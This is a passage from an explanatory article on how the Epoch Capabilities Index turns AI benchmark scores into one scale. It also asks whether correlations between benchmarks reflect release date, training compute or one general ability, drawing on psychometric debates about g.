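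The formula also gives the ECI scale its units. A ten-point increase in ECI multiplies a model's odds of success (its score divided by one minus its score) by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on WeirdML and by e^2.1, or about 8.2, on ARC-AGI. Each multiplier is the same anywhere on the scale, which is the sense in which Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear. But this constancy comes from the assumed shape of the curve. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

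### Comparing two models that share no test

Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. The logarithm is called the log-odds of the score. When two models take the same benchmark, the difficulty cancels, so the capability gap between them is the difference in their log-odds divided by the slope. If no benchmark is common to both, a third model that has taken a test with each of them can serve as the link. Suppose these were the only scores available:

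| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | no score | 77% |

These are real scores from an early version of the index, in which slopes of 0.15 for GSM8K and 0.25 for OTIS Mock AIME fit the data reasonably well. On GSM8K, the log-odds are 0.85 for Llama 2-70B and 2.31 for GPT-4o mini. Dividing the difference by the slope gives 1.47 / 0.15, so GPT-4o mini is about 10 points more capable. On OTIS Mock AIME, the log-odds are −2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 1.21 for o3-mini. The same calculation gives 3.80 / 0.25, so o3-mini is about 15 points more capable than GPT-4o mini and about 25 points more capable than Llama 2-70B. Epoch's full fit, with many more links, had Llama 2-70B and o3-mini 24 points apart.

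Estimating the slopes from the scores also requires more than one linking model. If two models are 1 unit of log-odds apart on one test and 2 units apart on another, the second test has twice the slope of the first. Real scores give inconsistent results, so fitting finds the values that best match all the scores together.

A link can be weak when a score is close to 0% or 100%. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4o mini on GSM8K (92% against 91%) but worse on OTIS Mock AIME (1% against 7%). With GPT-4 as the only link, the gap between Llama 2-70B and o3-mini would be 34 points instead of 25, and most of that increase comes from the six-percentage-point difference on OTIS Mock AIME, a hard test.

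This problem is especially severe for new benchmarks, because at first nearly every model does badly on them. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.15, models at 140 and 150 should score about 1% and 5%. If it has a difficulty of 185 and a slope of 0.10, the same models should score about 1% and 3%. A few noisy scores aren't enough to distinguish these cases, despite the 15-point gap in difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The problem can also make a new leading model's index value uncertain, since the tests that are still hard for it have the least data.

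### Which scores go in

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards and the other 14 from developers' own reports. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as GSM8K and MMLU, which Epoch needs to place older models on the index. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them. METR's time horizon is one of the 32 outside measures, so the current index agrees with time horizons partly because it includes them.

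Developers may report only the results that make their models look good. Epoch's own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce this bias because their results are published whatever the outcome. But mixing sources makes scores harder to compare, because outside evaluators don't all give models the same tools and instructions. Epoch AI lists comparability as something that still needs work. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, a change of procedure reordered the models, so such differences could matter a good deal for individual benchmarks.

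Every score has to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out ratings based on head-to-head votes. Epoch then corrects for guessing and for known errors in the test. If *g* is the score from random guessing and *t* is the highest attainable score, the corrected score is

(raw score − g) / (t − g)

To correct for guessing, a raw score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers, so the maximum score is taken to be 57%, and GPT-5's 27% on those tiers becomes 27 / 57, or 47%. This large change relies on an error rate and on the assumption that models get no credit on faulty problems. If they sometimes do, the corrected scores are too high. Epoch has since published a corrected version of FrontierMath, and the index uses only the newer score for models tested on both versions.

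Many models can run at several settings, such as with more or less time to think, and the setting can make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME without extended thinking and 78% with it. For each benchmark, Epoch takes the highest score across all settings with the same model name and release date. This shows a model's best performance on each benchmark, but the scores may not all come from one setting that a customer could choose. Taking the highest score also favours models that evaluators have run more often. If two settings are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the higher score will on average be 1.7 points too high.

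Finally, each model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after these corrections. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. Epoch used to accept any four scores, so a model could qualify with only results near 0% or 100%, which are weak evidence of its level. The stricter rule may be harder for the best new models to meet. For example, the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is now 100%, which no longer counts towards the four.

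### From least squares to a Bayesian fit

The 2025 version in Ho and colleagues' paper used least squares. It chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme parameter values. The fit took a few seconds and produced one best value for each parameter, so the researchers estimated uncertainty separately. They shifted a model's capability away from its best value until the overall error grew by 5%, and used the size of the shift as the error bar. A later version of the index resampled the scores many times and repeated the fit each time.

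Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a new method in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* on 4 November 2026. The index now uses a Bayesian model, which keeps the same S-curve but estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter. It starts from prior distributions, which describe what values are plausible before any scores are considered. The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. For slopes, Epoch estimates from the data how much benchmarks tend to vary, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one. This should help with new benchmarks, whose scores alone can't determine the slope. Neither version uses release date, developer or computing power, so any trend in the index over time comes from the scores.

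The fit produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that explain the scores well turn up more often. A model's ECI is its average capability over all these sets, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Counting the share of sets in which one model is more capable than another is a better way to compare them than checking whether their intervals overlap. If a test is harder than it seemed, the estimates for all models that took it are affected, so the gap between two models that took the same tests may be much more certain than either model's ECI.

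The treatment of noise has changed too. Least squares counts a miss of 3 points equally whether the expected score is 50% or 97%, and on every benchmark alike. The new version assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's own noise level. (The distribution can't produce exact zeros or ones, so Epoch first moves those scores to 0.001 and 0.999.) With σ_b at 0.1, the typical value in Epoch's prior, actual scores scatter around the expected score with a standard deviation of 10 points when μ is 50% and 3.4 points when μ is 97%.

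Luck with the questions would produce a noise level as high as 0.1 only on a test of about 25 independent questions, and many benchmarks have hundreds. If the fitted values are close to 0.1, most of what the formula treats as noise must have other sources, such as differences in how evaluators ran the test, or models that really are better at some subjects than their general level suggests. The Claude models' advantage in software engineering would count as noise, for example. The fit also treats a model's deviations from its expected scores as independent across benchmarks. But a model that beats its expected score on one software test will probably do so on the next, so if most of its scores are on software tests, its interval is likely to be too narrow.

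### Two anchor models fix the scale

The scores alone don't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores the same. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving one benchmark, the sentence-completion test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The current version makes the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes average 1 (as a geometric mean), and then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 always 150:

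ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

where the capabilities on the right are on the original scale. Epoch does this separately for every set of plausible values, so the two anchors have no interval of their own. Their uncertainty hasn't gone away but shows up in the intervals of the other models, and it grows with distance from the anchors. If the true gap between the anchors is 5% larger than estimated, a model listed at 170 should be at about 168, while one at 151 barely moves.

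The conversion can also be used to check how stable the index has been. On the 2025 scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one unit equals about 23.8 ECI points. GPT-4, at 1.60, converts to 125.0, and Epoch AI listed it at 126.2 in early September 2026. The 2025 paper lists 15 notable models besides the two anchors, and all convert to within 2.5 points of their September values, although the set of benchmarks had grown from 38 to 59. The check is weaker than it looks because many of the underlying scores for these older models are the same, but it does show that adding new tests has not substantially changed the older part of the curve. Small shifts are normal because every new score changes the joint fit, so a model's value can move even when nobody has tested it again.

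### How well one number reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities. They chose one to see whether the simplest approach would give useful results.

The 2025 fit explained 71% and 81% of the variance on well-covered benchmarks, which still leaves room for large errors. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, explaining 71% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of 13 points, and explaining 81% leaves 11. In the early version of the index, the June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 146 and GPT-5 mini (at high effort) was at 144, but Gemini scored 10% on FrontierMath and GPT-5 mini scored 20%. The index is good for placing a model within the overall progress from 2023 to today, but much less reliable for predicting which of two similar models will do better on a particular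 test.

Both percentages also somewhat overstate the formula's accuracy, because they measure how well it reproduces the scores used to fit it. The fit estimated 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from 1,324 scores, or about one free parameter for every five scores. Predicting scores left out of the fit is a tougher test.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, rebuilds the index with either one or four abilities per test-taker and compares how well each version predicts left-out scores. In the four-axis version, each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The post names the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and legacy question answering. The four-axis version predicted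 the left-out scores far better, by about 1,000 points on the post's measure, with an uncertainty of 33.

This is weaker evidence against a single number than it looks, because the test-takers included groups of humans as well as AI models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single scale can fit both, so part of the improvement probably doesn't come from differences among AI models. The data were also too sparse to determine four axes on their own. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs found different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. For now, one axis may be about as much as anyone can estimate reliably for most models, even if it is too few to describe them.

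### Fitted weights and hand-set weights

The ECI has no published list of weights, because the weight of a score depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Under the formulas above, a score fixes a model's capability with a standard error of roughly 2σ_b / (α√(μ(1 − μ))). Since more precise scores count for more, the weight is roughly proportional to

α² × μ(1 − μ) / σ_b²

A score therefore counts most on a steep, low-noise benchmark where the model is expected to get about half the marks. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about three times as much weight as WeirdML for a model at 155. For a model at 173, which has nearly saturated ARC-AGI, WeirdML has about four times as much weight as ARC-AGI. Epoch's FAQ says that results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. This is true for leading models, because the hard tests are at their level,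 but a very hard test provides almost no information about a weak model.

The alternative is to choose the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis does this for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests that it runs itself, and for its indices for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the profession weights on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in the field. The legal index gives 30% to legal knowledge, 25% to multi-step office work, 15% each to reasoning and to not making things up, 10% to long documents and 5% to using business software.

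Anyone can see what counts in an average like this. A gain of 10 points on the legal knowledge test adds 3 points to the legal index, whatever the model or its starting score. Under the ECI's formula, a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark implies three times as much added capability as a rise from 45% to 55%, though with less certainty. A hand-weighted score also stays the same when other models are added to the table.

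A hand-weighted average has the drawbacks that led Epoch to build the ECI. It needs a score from every model on every test, and it can't rise above 100%. Once the tests saturate, someone has to replace them, and scores from before and after the change can't be compared unless they are linked in some way. So a hand-weighted average is better for choosing among current models for a known kind of work, while the ECI is better for tracking progress over many years.

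Artificial Analysis gives a legal test more weight because lawyers often do that kind of task, while the ECI gives a benchmark more weight if its scores separate models cleanly, regardless of how useful the task is. If abstract puzzles separate models better than bookkeeping does, they will count for more, whatever the demand for bookkeepers.

The ECI still depends on which benchmarks people choose to include. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though no model has answered any new questions. Suppose a model has four equally informative scores, three of which imply a capability of 150 and one 158. Its ECI is about 152. If the fourth benchmark is split in two, the ECI rises to about 153.2, and the interval narrows because the four pieces of evidence now seem to be five. An item response model fitted to individual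 questions would avoid this problem.

Closely related benchmarks have a similar effect. The September list includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of the computer-use test OSWorld, and several software tests, including SWE-bench Verified, Aider Polyglot, GSO and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each added software test increases the influence of software on the index, much as a larger percentage in Artificial Analysis's table would, but without anyone having to state the percentage.

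## How much of the correlation comes from newer and larger models being better at everything?

The Epoch Capabilities Index can place models on one scale because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Some of that correlation would exist even if the skills were unrelated. Developers have improved nearly every skill since 2019, so a 2025 model beats a 2020 model at coding, biology and law. Large models also tend to beat small ones released in the same month. Both facts make benchmarks correlate, so a forecaster needs to know how much correlation remains after accounting for release date and model size.

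### Any two rising quantities correlate

Yule described this problem in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). He compared the share of marriages held in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual significance test, the odds against such a result arising by chance were many millions to one, yet Yule thought the idea of a causal connection absurd. The test assumes that the observations are independent. But a year with a low share of church weddings usually follows another such year, so 46 years of data contain much less information than 46 independent observations.

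Yule illustrated this problem with two smooth waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But each wave is nearly a straight line over a short stretch, so someone who sees only that stretch will usually find a correlation close to 1 or −1.

Two unrelated series can appear correlated even if neither has a built-in trend. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 50 values in each walk, the standard test found a "significant" relationship about three quarters of the time. When they compared the changes between successive values instead, the false positive rate fell to 8%. They recommend analysing both values and changes. In one real example they cite, a regression for British consumption explained 99% of the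 variation in the values and none of the variation in the changes.

Unlike Yule's marriage data, AI benchmark scores have an obvious common cause. Developers keep adding computing power and data and improving their training methods, which raises many scores at once. The correlation between two skills is therefore real, but a forecaster may learn little more from it than that both have been improving. A few years of steady progress in both is roughly one observation of two rising trends, no matter how many models were tested.

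### Two unrelated skills

Suppose scores on two skills each rise by 60 points over five years, and developers release models evenly over this period. Each model's two scores deviate from the trend randomly and independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model that is unusually good at one skill for its date is therefore no more likely than other models from that date to be good at the other skill.

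Scores spread evenly over a range of 60 points have a variance of 60² / 12, or 300. The noise is independent for each skill, so it adds 8², or 64, to each skill's variance but nothing to the covariance. The correlation across all models is therefore 300 / (300 + 64), or 0.82. Among models released within a single year, the trend covers only 12 points, so its variance falls to 12 while the noise stays the same.

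| Release dates span | Variance from the trend | Variance from noise | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 300 | 64 | 0.82 |
| 2 years | 48 | 64 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 12 | 64 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.82 is higher than most of the average correlations found for real benchmarks, yet here it arises only because both skills improve over time. If progress on the first skill suddenly sped up, the second would keep improving at the same rate, and a forecaster who relied on the correlation would wrongly expect it to speed up too.

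### Taking release date out of real scores

One check is to detrend the scores, which means removing the part that release date alone predicts, and then correlate what is left. Krakauer did this for the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks (MMLU, MATH, GSM8K, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond). He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between these distances were positive, averaging 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. On four benchmarks, which gave him 22 models, it fell from 93% to 81%.

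Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an average of 0.82 for the raw scores, which comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. On the core five benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance, which implies an average raw correlation of about 0.88. On the same benchmarks, then, the correlation falls from about 0.88 to 0.71.

This doesn't mean that release date contributes only 0.17. The correlation between two benchmarks A and B splits into two parts:

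r(A, B) = r(A, date) × r(B, date) + r(leftovers) × √[(1 − r(A, date)²)(1 − r(B, date)²)]

The last factor shrinks the leftover correlation because that correlation applies only to the variance that date doesn't explain. Release date explains 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, and the detrended scores correlate at 0.47. If all these figures refer to the same models, date contributes 0.58 to the raw correlation of 0.76, and everything else contributes 0.18. Across all five benchmarks, the averages fit if date explains about 57% of the variance. By this accounting, about two thirds of the raw correlation comes from release date. The remaining variation is smaller, but scores on the different benchmarks still largely move together within it.

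With 19 models, we can be much more certain that this agreement exists than of how large it is. Probably none of Krakauer's 10,000 shuffled tables matched the detrended first component (p < 0.0001). Without detrending, leaving out any single model changed the first component's direction by less than 6 degrees. But for a single pair of benchmarks, a detrended correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.88.

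Subtracting a straight-line trend may also remove too little of the shared improvement. Krakauer's overall capability score rises faster from mid-2024, when models began to spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. If several benchmarks speed up together, subtracting a straight line leaves the same bend in all of them, and that bend shows up as correlation in the detrended scores. One could also follow Granger and Newbold and correlate the gains from each model to its successor.

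Studies with more models confirm that date matters a great deal. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. Zhu ran the closest thing to Krakauer's test on recent models, with the same 96 configurations from July 2026. Release date explained about half the variance in the main factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. (These are shares of the variance that three factors have in common, so they aren't comparable with Krakauer's.)

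Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points and reports the observed 14.9 as a miss. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or one twice as large. Keeping only one configuration per model left 89 models and gave a drop of 24 points. After adjustment, parallel analysis still supported only one factor, so newer models also have a dominant common factor that release date doesn't explain.

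### Training compute as a second common cause

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, four months before Llama 2 70B. On Krakauer's scale, where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100, GPT-4 scores 58 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scores 0. The older model scored higher, so release date doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI used far more training compute, the total amount of calculation done in training. For most language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text).

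Differences in training compute can make benchmark scores correlate even among models released on the same day. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best benchmark score that models reach after further training, for a given amount of pre-training compute. That score rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of compute, and the curve was fairly stable over time for four of the six tasks studied. If scores on two benchmarks both follow such curves, they will correlate across models of different sizes, even if the skills tested have nothing else in common.

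Kearns tested this on the BIG-Bench Hard scores of his 4,395 open models, measuring size by parameter count. For each task, he fitted an S-curve of score against the logarithm of size. The share of variance explained by size ranged from 12%, on a logic puzzle about who is lying, to 52%, on a task about humorous misspellings of names. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 before removing the effect of size and 0.48 after. Applying the earlier formula to these averages puts size's contribution at about half of the raw correlation.

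His claim that the general factor is a proxy for scale is too strong given these figures. Size explained only 47% of the variance in the main factor, and an average correlation of 0.48 is close to what psychologists find in human test batteries. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of compute, since two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Controlling for compute with better data might remove more of the correlation.

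Developers rarely publish either number for leading commercial models, and Zhu found compute estimates for only 58 configurations. Among these, adjusting for date alone lowered the main factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that the two predictors overlap because later models are also larger. Overlap would explain why compute adds little, but not why the drop gets smaller. The drop may be smaller because adding compute removes proportionally more from the minor factors, which raises the main factor's share. With only 58 configurations, the difference could also be due to chance. This result therefore isn't good evidence that compute is unimportant once date is known.

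### Restriction of range among frontier models

Comparing only frontier models from the same few months holds both date and compute roughly constant. It also makes the models so similar that correlations fall for a purely statistical reason, known as restriction of range. If two tests correlate at *r* among all models, and the models selected have a standard deviation on the first test that is a fraction *u* of the original, the new correlation is

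*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the tests have a straight-line relationship with even scatter and *r* is 0.8, halving the spread between models lowers the correlation to 0.55, and cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.32. The correlation falls because the differences between models are smaller relative to the scatter, even though the relationship between the tests is the same.

The same effect explains Epoch AI's warning about benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. In its newsletter, Epoch AI says the high correlation between METR's time horizons and FrontierMath partly reflects old models, even though current models differ on them. In Krakauer's data, by contrast, HumanEval, a coding test, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He suggests that the two skills are nearly independent, but early models have no MMLU-Pro scores and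 many recent ones score near the top of HumanEval, so there is little variation left to correlate.

*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) demonstrates restriction of range, though for tests of social bias rather than capability. Among ten frontier models, a test called Marked Personas had a reliability of 0.39, meaning that results from its two halves agreed only weakly on which models were more biased. Adding six weaker models raised the reliability to 0.71 with no change to the test. If a test gives inconsistent results for a group of similar models, its low correlation with another test is little evidence that the two measure different things.

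Recent models can still differ enough for a strong correlation to appear. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between the software test SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 frontier models from ten developers. On the software test, the 29 models from 2025 onwards range from 42% to 81%. The five earlier ones range from 17% to 49%, which is too narrow to detect a link with so few models. But scores nearly doubled within about a year and a half, so part of the 0.72 probably comes from release date again. Within individual developers the correlation is above 0.87, but this isn't necessarily stronger evidence, because one company's successive releases are much like Yule's time series.

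### Has the general factor weakened since early 2024?

Krakauer argues that the correlation has weakened over time. In his PCA of four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in March 2023 to March 2024, to 80% in April to September 2024, and to 64% after that. He argues that developers at first all took the same approach, training ever larger models on more text, and then began to specialise in areas such as reasoning and coding.

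The 64% comes from only four models. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the figure is compatible with anything from no common factor to a fairly strong one. Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period, above the old cut-off of 1. That is inconsistent with a share of 64%, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and 64% of 4 is 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the second. The ratio he gives between the first two components implies a second eigenvalue of about 1.4. He accepts that four models are too few for parallel analysis and calls the second factor suggestive.

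Krakauer is more confident about the earlier decline, which also appears with five benchmarks (from 92% to 77%). But the four-benchmark comparison has only eight and seven models in the two periods, and the five-benchmark comparison has seven in each. The average correlation on four benchmarks fell from 0.90 to 0.73, a difference that would be within one standard error for a single pair of benchmarks. A separate test for a break in early 2024 gave p = 0.004, but it used a set of models that grew by one at each step, so consecutive steps shared almost all their models. Krakauer acknowledges that such a sequence is not a standard time series and that the test does not distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden change.

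Even if the decline in the first component's share is real, restriction of range could have caused it rather than specialisation. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the later models had less room to differ on the easier tests. Telling the two explanations apart would require tests on which the later models' scores still vary widely.

### The clusters that remain

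Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on the core five benchmarks and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which he calls the reasoning cluster, correlated at 0.59. GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53, and he calls them the execution cluster, since they involve working through arithmetic or code step by step. Correlations between the clusters were negative, down to −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Detrending gives the same grouping. The two pairs then correlate at 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

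Seven of the ten leftover correlations were negative, mostly because of how the leftovers are calculated. Krakauer takes them as a sign of trade-offs, such as knowledge coming at the expense of code, but they could appear even if a model improved at everything. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, subtracting the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five leftovers must then add up to about zero, so when one is high the others are on average low. Five quantities with equal variance that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

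The two positive pairs need another explanation, which may be the difficulty of the tests rather than the type of skill they measure. Scores on GSM8K and HumanEval rose early and then levelled off, while scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond had more room to rise. A linear method like PCA can't fit such curves with one component, so its errors will tend to group the easy tests together and the hard ones together. This would explain why GSM8K and MATH fall into different clusters even though both test mathematics. The grouping is only partly stable over time. The leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the period to March 2024 to 0.13 in the next, while the one between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed close to −0.75, with seven models in each period.

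## Is there one underlying ability, or do developers improve many separate ones at once?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even after controlling for release date and size. How far a forecaster can rely on this correlation depends on its cause. If better training raises one ability that every task draws on, coding and biology will keep improving together, whatever developers choose to work on. If developers improve the two skills through separate work, the correlation lasts only as long as they fund both. A company could then move its biology budget to coding, and a forecaster could not predict from the past correlation that the two trends were about to diverge.

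Greg Burnham, who wrote the Epoch AI analysis of "Claudiness", calls these two possibilities the "deep" and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Burnham sees signs of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go but useless for anything else. Early large language models learned only to predict fairly unselected web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

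### Why the scores look nearly the same

Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of a part common to all tests, with a variance of 3 across models, and a part specific to that test, with a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. The common part is the model's general ability in the deep world, but in the contingent world it could be the developer's budget, split evenly between subjects so that every separate ability rises with it. Both worlds produce the same correlations, the same first principal component and the same fit for a one-number index such as the ECI, so collecting more scores of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

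The two worlds would look different only when a developer favours some skills over others. Claude models may be an example, since they are strong in software and relatively weak in mathematics, which matches Anthropic's apparent priorities. Burnham counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which developers improve many separate abilities at once.

The answer is probably somewhere in between. A forecaster needs to know how much a gain in one skill carries over to others, but correlations don't show this, just as they don't show whether there is one underlying ability. Psychologists found the same problem when they argued about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold.

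### Three explanations from psychology

Spearman attributed the correlations between test scores to a single common cause. If he was right, no correlation should remain once the common factor is removed, but larger sets of tests showed that some did, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Later psychologists kept the general factor (usually written *g*) and added smaller factors to account for the remaining correlations.

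By 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had shown that the correlations don't require a common cause. For example, each test score could be the sum of a random 70% of a large number *N* of small, independent skills, each with a variance of 1. The variance of each score is then 0.7*N*. Two such tests share on average 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the *N* skills, so their covariance is 0.49*N*. Their correlation is therefore 0.49 / 0.7, or 0.7, even though there is no general ability and every skill is irrelevant to about 30% of the tests.

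If one test draws on a share *p* of the skills and the other on a share *q*, the correlation is √*p* × √*q*. This is the product of two numbers, one for each test, which is the pattern Spearman took as the sign of a common factor.

Shalizi simulated a version of this with 1,000 imaginary people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Five hundred of the abilities could affect several tests, and the rest could each affect only one. Only three abilities affected all 11. A factor analysis nevertheless found one factor that described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard statistical test for having just one factor (p = 0.71). The 48% was on the high side, as the average over 1,000 repetitions with newly drawn abilities was 29%.

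In *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, van der Maas and colleagues (2006) propose a third explanation, mutualism, in which mental processes start out unrelated but help each other grow, as reading and vocabulary do. In a simple case with two skills, each skill's final level is its own independent starting capacity plus a fraction *m* of the other's final level. The correlation between the two skills is then 2*m* / (1 + *m*²), which is 0.55 when *m* is 0.3.

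These explanations differ on what happens to skill B when training raises skill A by 10 points. In Thomson's model, the effect on B depends on which small skills the training improves. If it improves all the small skills that A uses, B gains 7 points, because A also uses 70% of B's small skills. But a developer could also train only the small skills that A uses and B doesn't, and then B would gain nothing.

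| Explanation | Correlation in the example | Gain in B when training raises A by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One common ability | 0.75 | 10 |
| Overlapping small skills (Thomson) | 0.70 | 7 if training improves all of A's skills, otherwise 0 to 10 |
| Skills that help each other (mutualism) | 0.55 | 3 |
| Separate abilities with a shared budget | 0.75 | 0 |

Thomson's model is partly plausible for benchmarks, since nearly all of them require reading a question closely and answering in a set format. But for shared skills alone to produce the average correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 found in studies of language models, each benchmark would have to draw on 70% to 80% of all the skills in which models differ. That is a large share for tests of subjects as different as law and arithmetic. Some of the correlation probably has another source, such as differences in training compute, since more compute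 improves many skills together.

### Can factor analysis tell these apart?

Shalizi argues that factor analysis can't show whether there is one underlying ability, because it finds a general factor whenever all the tests correlate positively with each other. In his notes *Factor Models in Statistics*, he applies the Frobenius–Perron theorem, which concerns matrices with positive entries, to factor models. The theorem implies that the largest factor must correlate positively with every test, whatever produced the scores, so finding a general factor adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate.

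The size of a general factor can also be misleading. Shalizi filled correlation tables for five imaginary tests with random positive numbers, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. In his first example, it accounted for 56%, which rose to 68% when he dropped the test that fitted worst. Psychologists tend to accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with existing ones, which he thinks makes a strong general factor almost inevitable. New benchmarks don't have to correlate with existing ones to be accepted, so this part of the criticism applies less to language models.

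Test scores can all correlate positively and still require any number of dimensions to describe, as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer points out in Cato Unbound (2007). For example, if two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, two history tests also correlate at 0.8, and each mathematics test correlates at 0.1 with each history test, the first principal component weights all four tests equally and explains 50% of the variance. A second component, which contrasts mathematics with history, explains another 40%.

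Defenders of *g*, including the blogger Dalliard in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, have replied that Shalizi leaves out the best evidence. Dalliard also accuses him of misstating key facts. In a long-standing defence of *g*, *g: Artifact or Reality?*, Jensen (1986) says that general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate highly, provided the tests are numerous and varied. Krakauer cites a later study that puts these correlations above 0.95. If a general factor only reflected the choice of tests, different sets of tests should produce different factors.

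This is a good answer to the complaint about test selection, but it doesn't identify the cause, because independent skills can produce a general factor that is just as stable. In Thomson's model, the total score on ten tests that each use 70% of the skills would correlate with the total on ten other such tests at 7 / 7.3, or 0.96.

The two sides are also partly defending different claims. Shalizi accepts that a single cause might exist and that test scores can help predict things like grades and salaries, but he objects to treating the factor as evidence of a cause. Krakauer similarly distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a capacity that makes people do well. A forecaster can estimate an existing model's missing score from the regularity alone, but needs to know the cause to predict what happens when developers change how they train models.

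### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

AI researchers can train a copy of a model on a single subject and see what else changes, which psychologists can't do with a person. Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Researchers often choose mathematics because a program can check the final answers.

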